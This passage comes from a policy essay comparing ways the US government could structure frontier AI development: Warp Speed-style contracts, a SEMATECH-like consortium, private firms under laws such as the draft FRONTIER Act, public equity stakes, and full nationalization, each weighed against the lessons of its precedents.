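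Pfizer qualified for these terms by certifying that it was a "nontraditional" defense contractor. The project counted as a prototype because Pfizer would demonstrate that it could make and ship 100 million doses during a pandemic. A frontier AI company could probably qualify just as easily. But the government bought another 200 million doses through ordinary procurement contracts worth $4 billion, because Pfizer had not yet finished the prototype project.

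NPR (2020) reported in September that the use of an intermediary bypassed the oversight and transparency of traditional federal contracting. The following month, Representative Lloyd Doggett complained that the administration was ignoring the House's requests for information on pandemic spending, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2020). The program replied that it could not release confidential business information but would give Congress and the public more details when the law allowed. HHS later published the Pfizer agreement with many delivery dates and part of the termination clause blacked out. Knowledge Ecology International had to use information requests and lawsuits to obtain most of the contracts in its collection, *United States of America*.

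GAO confirmed much of this criticism in July 2021. Three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through other transaction agreements, but had not correctly labeled at least $1.6 billion of it in the federal spending database. The database also showed $7.2 billion going to ATI, which kept about 0.12% and passed nearly all of the money to five drug companies. The database named only the intermediary for Pfizer's $2 billion.

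The Defense Department normally has to notify Congress at least 30 days before using a prototype agreement worth more than $500 million. A pandemic relief law relaxed that rule, and the department reported all five of its vaccine agreements within a week after making them. Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca started work before agreeing with the government on terms such as the total cost and clinical trial details. The parties took two to five months to finish those agreements.

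GAO was also concerned about how much the Army relied on ATI. For a project on wearable devices that detect Covid, ATI analyzed the bidders' costs before an Army official decided whether the prices were fair. A firm in that position could influence a decision that belongs to the government, so federal guidance calls for closer supervision. GAO examined six agreements that went through ATI and found that the Army had not documented this risk for any of them. GAO made 14 recommendations to the agencies, which accepted 11.

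These are failures of record-keeping and supervision, and GAO did not find that they made any vaccine less safe. Separate laws required vaccine makers to give the FDA their trial data, whatever their contracts said. For an AI model, the contract might be the only document that requires safety tests or incident reports. If that contract were not public, nobody outside the program would know what the company had promised.

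### How far a frontier model resembles a vaccine

The government knew it was buying 100 million doses of one vaccine from Pfizer to prevent one disease. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Officials who approved one version for one job would learn little about the next version or about other jobs.

Scientists also agreed on how to find out whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer planned to give about half of 30,000 volunteers the vaccine and the rest a placebo, so researchers could compare how many people in each group fell ill. The FDA had published guidance on the results it wanted. Nobody has a comparable trial for a general AI model. Testers can check whether a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack, but a reassuring result may only mean that they asked the wrong questions.

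OpenAI's proposed federal rules for frontier models leave out much of the testing system, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal describes how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the limits or who should do the assessing. The institute concludes that most of what would make the rules work does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

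Regulation is an even larger difference. A company may not sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission, and this applied to Pfizer even though it took no public money for development. The FDA belongs to HHS, so it was not entirely outside Warp Speed, but it had its own legal powers and long experience. Congress first regulated vaccines in 1902. By contrast, CAISI's tests are voluntary, and it cannot forbid a release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the one binding federal rule aimed at frontier developers, a 2023 order to share safety test results, ended with the change of administration.

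Supporters can reply that the government could create the missing institutions as part of the program. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that federal agencies already have resources no company can match, such as classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on biological and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says the government's present capacity is insufficient and proposes a much larger CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. This is a sensible plan, but it would take time, whereas the FDA was ready when Warp Speed began. A program that started buying before the new regulator was ready would lack the safeguard that made the vaccine program's speed acceptable.

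Another reply is that the government could buy something narrower than a general model, such as a system that finds and repairs flaws in water utilities' software. It could test the system on flaws that engineers already know about. The Institute for Progress proposes a national effort to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, with a defined goal called Security Level 5. It does not present this as another Warp Speed, but the proposal fits the vaccine precedent better than Laye's does, because engineers could test the defenses against a published standard.

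Guaranteed demand would also matter more for narrow products than for general models. A vaccine maker in 2020 had to worry that the pandemic might fade before the company recovered its costs. Frontier companies already have plenty of customers for general models, so a government promise to buy them would probably not change their plans much. Few customers will pay for the strongest protection against foreign spies, so a large public order could persuade companies to develop it.

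Starting production before testing is finished is more dangerous with AI than with vaccines. An untested vaccine does no harm in a freezer, but an untested model can do harm as soon as training ends, because spies may steal it or its developer may use it internally. The government could pay for data centers in advance without much danger, but paying companies to train models faster than anyone could test them would add a safety risk that the vaccine program mostly avoided.

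Officials could still borrow the best feature of Pfizer's agreement by withholding payment until an outside body had approved the product. But for an AI model, this condition would protect only the government's own users. Pfizer needed the FDA's permission to sell the vaccine to anyone in the country, whereas an AI company whose model failed the government's test would lose one contract and could still sell the model to everyone else.

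## The case for an industry consortium with public money, as in SEMATECH

In a consortium, AI companies would do only part of their work together and would remain free to sell their models to anyone. Pooling suits work that no company gains much by keeping to itself. Suppose one company devises a reliable way to tell whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The test would attract few customers to its chatbot, but if a rival without the test released a model that did help someone, the public would probably blame the whole industry. Companies have similar reasons to share ways of protecting weights from theft, and much of their research on why models misbehave. When they work separately, they pay for the same research several times, and each is tempted to wait for someone else to pay for it.

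In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls for a "SEMATECH for AI". It would fund "pre-competitive" research, which companies can share before they compete over products, and would be "narrow in scope, time-limited, and disciplined by real private capital". It would publish its results widely and close once it had done its job. Frazier's list of projects includes better tests of what models can do, which suit this kind of shared research. The search for new kinds of AI beyond language models, also on his list, is a poor fit because a company that found one would have every reason to keep it secret.

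### How SEMATECH worked

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985. Two years later 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to improve the way they made chips. Congress authorized the Defense Department to help pay for it, and the department assigned oversight to its research agency, DARPA. The federal government planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the members would at least match it.

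Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months each. Several executives said that technology spread most easily through this personal contact. An AI consortium could borrow safety researchers in the same way, though their employers would worry that they might share more than safety knowledge.

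Rivals who plan research together risk an antitrust suit, because they could use the same meetings to fix prices. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits to competition against its harms instead of condemning it automatically. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also faces only actual damages if it loses, rather than the triple damages that plaintiffs can normally collect. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls these protections a partial exemption.

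The exemption covers joint research but not agreements about what members may sell. AI companies could therefore jointly develop a test for biological weapons knowledge at fairly low legal risk. Agreeing never to release a model that failed the test would be legally riskier, because it would restrict competition between their products.

The government took part in SEMATECH's meetings but did not control its work. DARPA officials attended the board and the technical advisory board without being members, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review of lessons from the first five years. Congress had deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research program, but DARPA still had some influence through its funding. It doubted SEMATECH's first plan, and before providing funds in May 1988 it obtained a promise of a more detailed one, with at least 20% of the budget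 going to research outside the consortium.

The founding law, in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), required a memorandum of understanding between the department and SEMATECH. The memorandum was not legally a contract, so federal purchasing rules did not apply. Public money could cover no more than half the cost of the research. The department could use SEMATECH's inventions and trade secrets as a member could and pass them to its contractors for military work, but it could not pass them to anyone for commercial use. Officials could not otherwise disclose the members' technical secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act did not cover what SEMATECH gave the department in confidence. AI companies would probably want similar secrecy before describing their security failures to one another, and the public would then learn little about those failures.

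Congress relied on audits to protect the public's money. A commercial auditor reported each year on whether SEMATECH had spent its federal funds in line with the law, its charter and its annual plan. GAO then checked the auditor's work, until Congress repealed that requirement in 1995. In April 1992 GAO judged the audit for 1990 reliable, but noted that SEMATECH had not followed its suggestion to disclose payments to its former chief operating officer after he left. In another review, GAO asked members whether they had passed any of their SEMATECH costs back to the government. Five of the 13 that answered had put at least $3.7 million into the overhead they charged on federal contracts from 1987 to 1991, so taxpayers also paid a small part of the members' half.

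Auditors tracked SEMATECH's spending, and Congress expected an advisory council to judge the program itself. But GAO's *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities* (1989) found that the council had not yet met because nobody had appointed its industry members. A consortium for AI safety would need an outside body to judge the quality of its tests, and Congress would have to make sure that the body's members were appointed and that it met.

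Congress also set no conditions for ending the subsidy, an omission GAO criticized in 1992. DARPA wanted to phase out SEMATECH's dedicated money and fund individual projects that met military needs. SEMATECH officials objected that this would favor research ten years from use over technology that members could adopt in two or three. An AI consortium would probably have a similar dispute, with companies wanting tests for their next release and officials wanting research on controlling much more capable systems. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. According to Flamm and Wang, the members then paid more than before, and SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies.

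### What SEMATECH achieved

GAO's 1992 review found SEMATECH on schedule to show, by the end of that year, that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment. This fell short of its original mission to regain world leadership in manufacturing. American companies would match their Japanese competitors in equipment, but the Japanese companies would still make chips more cheaply because fewer of their chips were defective.

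SEMATECH had also changed course. It first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, building and using its own factory. In 1989 it learned that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, and moved much of its money to helping those suppliers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that this was not what they had joined for.

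Two of SEMATECH's achievements are useful guides for AI. It developed common methods for evaluating and approving equipment, which were influential because its members had about 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity. Many members also discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. AI companies may be in the same position with the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, but they cannot know without sharing what they have found.

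GAO relied heavily on interviews with participants, who had reasons to think well of SEMATECH. It also interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Their companies had generally gained little or nothing from the research, though five of the ten thought it was at least moderately helping the American industry compete.

The industry recovered, but how much SEMATECH contributed is uncertain. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* says the partnership helped revive the industry, and describes it as a model for the research consortium in the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. SEMATECH's own head, William Spencer, found it hard to pinpoint its role, according to Berkeley Lab's *Science and Technology in a Competitive World*. He cited Korean competition, which had hurt the Japanese, and changes in the cost of borrowing. Irwin and Klenow add a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement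 with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors. Accounts of the savings that members reported also differ. The Fulcrum reports that Intel saved $300 million on a total contribution of $17 million, whereas Irwin and Klenow give $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

### The dispute over research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' spending on research and development (R&D), using the accounts of 71 companies, including six members, from 1970 to 1993. They compared R&D spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, allowing for each company's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership was associated with a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in that share. In 1991, this was equivalent to about $300 million less R&D spending, or 9%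 of the industry's total.

Whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending bears on the case for a subsidy. Members should have spent more if it existed to make companies pay for research that also benefits their competitors, and less if it existed to stop them from repeating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow concluded that it mainly stopped repetition and argued that companies have enough reason to do that without public money.

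Their model shows how a member could save. If 14 equal companies each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches their contributions, the pool is worth 28% of one company's sales. If each dollar in the pool replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut that research by 28θ% of sales, and its total spending, including its contribution, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales implies that θ is about 0.09. On these assumptions, a dollar of SEMATECH research was worth about nine cents to a member, which had paid less than four cents for it.

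Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. The published tables had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of about one percentage point, should have been a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, but their estimates remained very uncertain. They think members probably did cut their research spending somewhat.

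Flamm and Wang also reject the conclusion about subsidies. Sharing the early steps of a project can make the later steps affordable, so companies that share may end up doing more research. And a company may neglect research that is worthwhile for society even when no competitor can copy it, because the inventor rarely captures the full value to users. The only thing they consider certain is that many members valued SEMATECH, since those members kept paying after the subsidy ended. That is good evidence that the companies benefited, but it is little help in judging whether the public benefit justified the subsidy.

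Lower spending would be harder to interpret in AI safety, because it could mean either that companies were wasting less or that they had left the search for problems to the consortium. Some duplication is also useful, since two teams with different tests may catch different faults. A chipmaker using a bad shared method would soon see defects in its chips, but an AI company might not learn that a shared test had missed a dangerous ability until someone used that ability.

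### The campaign for safer chipmaking

Chipmaking uses poisonous gases, and solvents that can harm workers' reproductive health. In 1992, when SEMATECH's funding was due for renewal, an alliance of community, labor and environmental groups called the Campaign for Responsible Technology made a rare attempt to attach a safety duty to a consortium's public money. It urged Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of SEMATECH and a line in its budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*.

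SEMATECH would not commit itself. Its spokesman said it was already doing a great deal, and it had found ways to recycle acids and to replace arsine, a toxic gas, with solid arsenic. But it was much less willing to give outsiders information. The campaign had asked in 1991 which dangerous substances SEMATECH used and how it planned to eliminate them, and SEMATECH did not answer. It broke off the discussion after a local organizer criticized it in the press. Two months later, on the day the campaign published its letters to two members of Congress, SEMATECH wrote that it was open to "constructive dialogue" but still did not list the substances.

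SEMATECH and a related organization later built environmental, safety and health programs over 15 years, Silicon Semiconductor reports, though it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. Some of the projects cut factories' use of utilities by 10% to 20%, which also saved the companies money. A consortium will do safety work of that kind fairly willingly. Members have less reason to pay for work that only protects other people, or to publish a list of hazards, so a sponsor that wants these things should make them a condition of funding.

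The campaign had some influence because SEMATECH needed Congress to renew its funds, but it lost this leverage when the subsidy ended. Senator Markey's office also focused on timing when it later wrote to the Commerce Department about federal grants to chip manufacturers. It urged the department to write enforceable protections for workers and nearby communities into the grants before signing them, and to direct some of its $11 billion research program toward safety.

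### Who decides on the products

SEMATECH did not design chips, and its bylaws barred it from selling them. Each member decided what products to make with the knowledge it gained, when to sell them, and what to do if customers complained. SEMATECH could show that a machine was unreliable, but a member could keep using it. An AI consortium organized the same way could write a test and run it on every member's models, but a company whose model failed could still release it, and the consortium would not be responsible for the result.

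A consortium can also leave out the companies that most need its help. SEMATECH's minimum contribution put off small chipmakers. At first, suppliers that improved their equipment with its money could offer it only to members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected, and in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right for members to order first. Giving members a head start makes sense for a manufacturing tool but would be perverse for a safety test. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership, and an AI consortium could go further by giving its safety tools to everyone.

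In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies pool their frontier models and carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, expand it if it went well, bring in the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

Belfield argues that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips, as much power as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. Belfield also thinks a shared project would be safer and more legitimate than one led by a technology giant or a single country. Belfield accepts that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

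Such a partnership would have to decide when to release its models, which SEMATECH never had to do with chips. Belfield proposes pairing it with regulators. Before training a model, developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. In time, regulators could also refuse deployment based on independent tests, and governments could deny advanced chips to developers that did not cooperate. An international agency would check that countries enforced the rules. This plan depends on institutions that Belfield expects to take years or decades to build. Governments would also find it hard to refuse the release of a model on which they had spent billions.

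### The Genesis Mission Consortium

The American government already has a consortium with the leading AI companies, the Genesis Mission Consortium, which dates from February 2026 but resembles SEMATECH mostly in name. Wilkinson reports that its partners pledged $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its competitor AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

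The Genesis partners' pledge is about 12 times SEMATECH's annual budget, before adjusting for inflation. But it includes AI tools and computing credits, which probably cost the companies less than their face value and may turn scientists into future customers. SEMATECH's members put cash into research they directed, to solve a problem they shared, whereas the Genesis partners are mainly supplying their products for scientific problems the government has chosen.

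The consortium has working groups that could take up shared safety tests. The Energy Department also has some bargaining power. It required large research teams to find a private partner before applying to a $293 million funding program, which gave companies a way into publicly funded science. In future rounds, it could require those partners to share test methods and security lessons with one another.

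## The case for private companies answering to general law

Supporters of the fourth view want the government to make and enforce rules for frontier AI but take no part in building it, mainly to keep regulation neutral. An agency that relies on a company's model for intelligence work will hesitate to take it off the market, and a Treasury that owns shares in the company loses money when a regulator delays a product. A government that is both customer and regulator could also threaten a harsh safety review to win a contract dispute.

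### Thierer and Bostrom

Policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the most sweeping case, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes outright government ownership, as well as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also sees a danger to free speech, and a government with a stake in a popular chatbot would indeed have a way to influence its answers.

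Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Laws against fraud and negligence already cover AI companies, but they mostly work after someone has been hurt. That may be enough when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but it is little use when a model helps someone make a pathogen. A convincing case for private companies therefore needs to include some duties that apply before release.

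In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies build AGI, with people and governments around the world free to buy shares. The host government, probably the United States, could stop a company from releasing an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect this bargain, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company.

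Bostrom also argues that such a company would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a nationalized project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, which is slightly more equal. But the coefficient is a better measure of who gets the money than of who has control. In his example, some shares carry one vote and the founders' shares carry 1,000, so a few people could run the company regardless of who received the profits.

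Some of Bostrom's safeguards against seizure would also weaken oversight. He suggests placing many of the company's data centers abroad, which would make it harder for the American government to shut down a dangerous model. In the version with a single company, the government might subsidize it, buy its stock and hold back its competitors, which comes close to the partnership this view is meant to avoid. He leaves the content of the safety rules to governments.

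### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published on June 2, 2026, would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, protect unreleased model weights, report critical incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Congress would build on existing frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and bar states from regulating the same risks.

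The central proposal would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. Organizations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess the leading developers, and these assessments would cover models used only internally.

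The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that companies could proceed whenever it missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days, and four companies submitted models in a month when it had staff to evaluate only two. The other two models could legally reach the public without a government evaluation.

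OpenAI's worry is reasonable, because without a deadline an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product for months. The blueprint also tells Congress to fund CAISI before giving it this job. But Congress could drop the deadline for the few models that show dangerous abilities in their developers' own tests, and make those wait until CAISI has finished.

Publishing the evaluation would give it some force. A company that ignored a published warning would struggle to defend itself in court if the model then hurt someone, and the blueprint rejects blanket legal protection for developers. The institute replies that the blueprint doesn't turn this principle into a workable standard, and that liability is what would give the other duties consequences.

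The institute also questions how independent the oversight would be. The annual auditor would compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. CAISI would work with the companies it was measuring to decide how to measure some of the hardest risks. The institute counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. It also warns that displacing state laws before the federal system works would leave a period with neither.

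Private companies can still have a strong regulator. Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a system that failed. A draft Senate bill would also let the government block releases.

### Audits in the two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft for public comment. Its main safety duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

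Under the draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations". They would audit whether large developers followed the transparency rules and judge whether the developers' frameworks reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. This answers part of the complaint about OpenAI's annual audit, because someone outside the company would examine the framework itself. Industry critics called the auditing regime "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups mainly objected to the three-year ban on state laws about AI development.

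In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier safety into a bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing and divides the outside checks into two parts.

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past three years |
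| What the outsider judges | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | A verifier licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The company | The company and the Under Secretary together |

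After a verifier reports a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate, and the Under Secretary receives this judgment within 30 days of the original report. If new information shows that an earlier finding was wrong, the verifier must file another report within a week. The assessment covers models used internally as well as public ones. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

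The bill tries to give verifiers an incentive to be honest. A verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. But the company still chooses and retains its verifier, and so few developers are large enough to need one that a verifier might lose much of its income by losing a single client. The bill requires GAO to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

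A company could also reject a verifier's advice. The bill fines companies for withholding access or failing to respond, but not directly for declining a recommendation, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The standard is also hard to apply. A company passes if its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. It could pass if its medical uses would probably save 5,000 lives. The verifier would have to estimate those benefits, but the company selling the model would have most of the information about them.

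The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company that built a model for a military program could argue that some of the most serious dangers fell outside the assessment. A law written for private companies may therefore have its largest gaps in projects where the government is a partner.

Neither proposal is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center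 measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

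The timetable in the FRONTIER Act could also produce the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology fears. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. If officials took the full 180 days, the first assessments would start about 18 months after enactment, while the limits on state law have no such delay.

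### Control without a formal project

Some researchers doubt that Washington will ever choose clearly between a state project and private companies. They predict a gradual process they call "soft nationalization", using the phrase more broadly than Thierer does. Frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers, and several laboratories are closely tied to the rest of a giant technology company. Taking over the industry would be expensive and legally difficult. The government can instead gain influence one policy tool at a time as its security worries grow.

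A government might begin by requiring reports or stationing officials inside the laboratories. Later it could require its approval for large training runs, restrict who may buy a model, or place its own people on company boards. Each step might look like ordinary regulation or contracting. The researchers forecast this but do not recommend it.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the forecast. The government arranged voluntary access to models before release, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the White House discussed owning shares in AI companies. The order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology is less clear evidence, because it was meant to pressure the company but also reduced the government's dealings with it.

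If the forecast is right, the government's control could grow without any document assigning the duties that go with it. For example, officials might read a company's test results every week, persuade it to keep a model from certain foreign customers, and hint that a large contract depends on giving the military early access. If the model then disabled a port, the company could point out that officials saw the results and raised no objection, and the officials could reply that they were only advising. A management and operating contract would at least have stated which of them was supposed to act. Informal influence also leaves little for Congress or a court to review.

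The FRONTIER Act would make some of this influence public. An emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce would have to state the basis for the order, notify Congress and, if the company sued, eventually defend the order in court. But the rule covers only restrictions imposed because of such a risk, so officials could still press a company through purchasing, export controls or its need for electricity.

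### Public stakes in AI companies

Share ownership would give the government another way to influence AI companies, one it already uses in other industries. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government holds shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often in return for federal money that originally came without that condition. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in exchange for stock.

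On June 5, Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in the big AI developers (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the Sanders plan and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

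By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company contribute 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's share would be worth $42 billion, according to the title of The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026). Other companies may not follow, since Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

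A 5% holding would give the government very little control. Its votes could not decide a board election unless other shareholders were almost evenly split, and they might count for less than 5%. If founders held a tenth of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the government's 5% of the shares would carry about 2.6% of the votes. The government could negotiate for a board seat, access to safety tests or a veto over certain decisions, but it could get those rights by contract without owning any shares. With half the shares and ordinary voting rights, however, the government could block any decision that needed a majority and would usually control the board.

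A stake would give the government a reason to regulate the company leniently, though it might also help an overseer if it brought regular contact with the company's directors. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* notes that a small gift of equity could cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced breakup, and warns against letting companies buy "political indulgence" this way. If a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42 billion, a safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $4.2 billion, and households expecting a dividend might also object to the delay.

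The government already faces this conflict to some extent, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in federal income tax. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, and no tax official has the job of raising one company's share price. Giving the fund an equal share of every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favor one of them, but the government would then lose more money from any safety rule that slowed them all.

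The bank rescues of 2008 are an imperfect precedent for government stakes in AI companies. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica points out that the stakes in the banks were temporary and mostly carried no votes, and that the government wanted solvent banks both as their regulator and as their owner. In AI, a regulator may have to stop a product that is making a lot of money. The two interests still partly overlap, since a catastrophe would also wipe out the value of the shares. But the cost of a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while the catastrophe may never happen and would mostly hurt people outside the company.

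An independent trustee could hold the government's shares without voting them or having contact with safety officials. That would limit the conflict of interest, but it would remove any oversight the stake might have provided. Public shareholding is therefore better for sharing profits than for supervising AI, and a tax could share the profits with less risk to the regulator's judgment.

### The case for full public ownership

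Full public ownership would at least give the government full control. Thierer calls such ideas "AI socialism" and notes that they revived after Anthropic decided its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. A defender of public ownership could ask why a private company should make that decision. A government-owned developer could leave a finished model unreleased for a year without reducing shareholders' dividends. Voters would also know whom to blame for a bad test or a hidden accident, whereas under soft nationalization they might never find out.

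The case for private companies also depends on regulators being able to resist the companies they regulate. Frontier developers have more money and expertise than CAISI, and they are already proposing rules for their own industry. Public ownership would remove the shareholders who profit from weak rules.

Nationalizing the AI companies would be expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI alone would cost about $840 billion at the value implied by the 5% offer. Bostrom raises the more serious objection that advanced AI could automate policing, propaganda and military force, so a government that owned all of it would need fewer people's cooperation to stay in power. Private ownership at least keeps some of these systems outside government control.

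Public owners racing China can also cut corners, so a state developer would need an outside regulator as much as a private one does. The United States already has this arrangement in nuclear power. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs reactors under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that can order them to shut down.

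## Safety testing: whether a sponsor can judge its own project

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission exists because Congress came to doubt that one agency could both promote nuclear power and judge its safety. A state AI project would raise the same doubt, since the government would want the model quickly and also have to test it.

Defenders of a state project say only the government has the information and staff to test for the worst dangers. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Intelligence agencies also know which computer attacks foreign states are attempting. Critics answer that a sponsor in a hurry will approve its own work. An official who has promised the president a finished model by spring will be tempted to choose easy tests or interpret an unclear result favorably.

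Both sides can be right, because one agency can sponsor a model while another tests it. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, although Anthropic builds and owns them. The need for secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to use government testers but a weak reason for government ownership. Those testers are harder to keep independent when they and the sponsor answer to the same president.

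### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947. In 1954 Congress gave it the conflicting jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and making sure it was safe.

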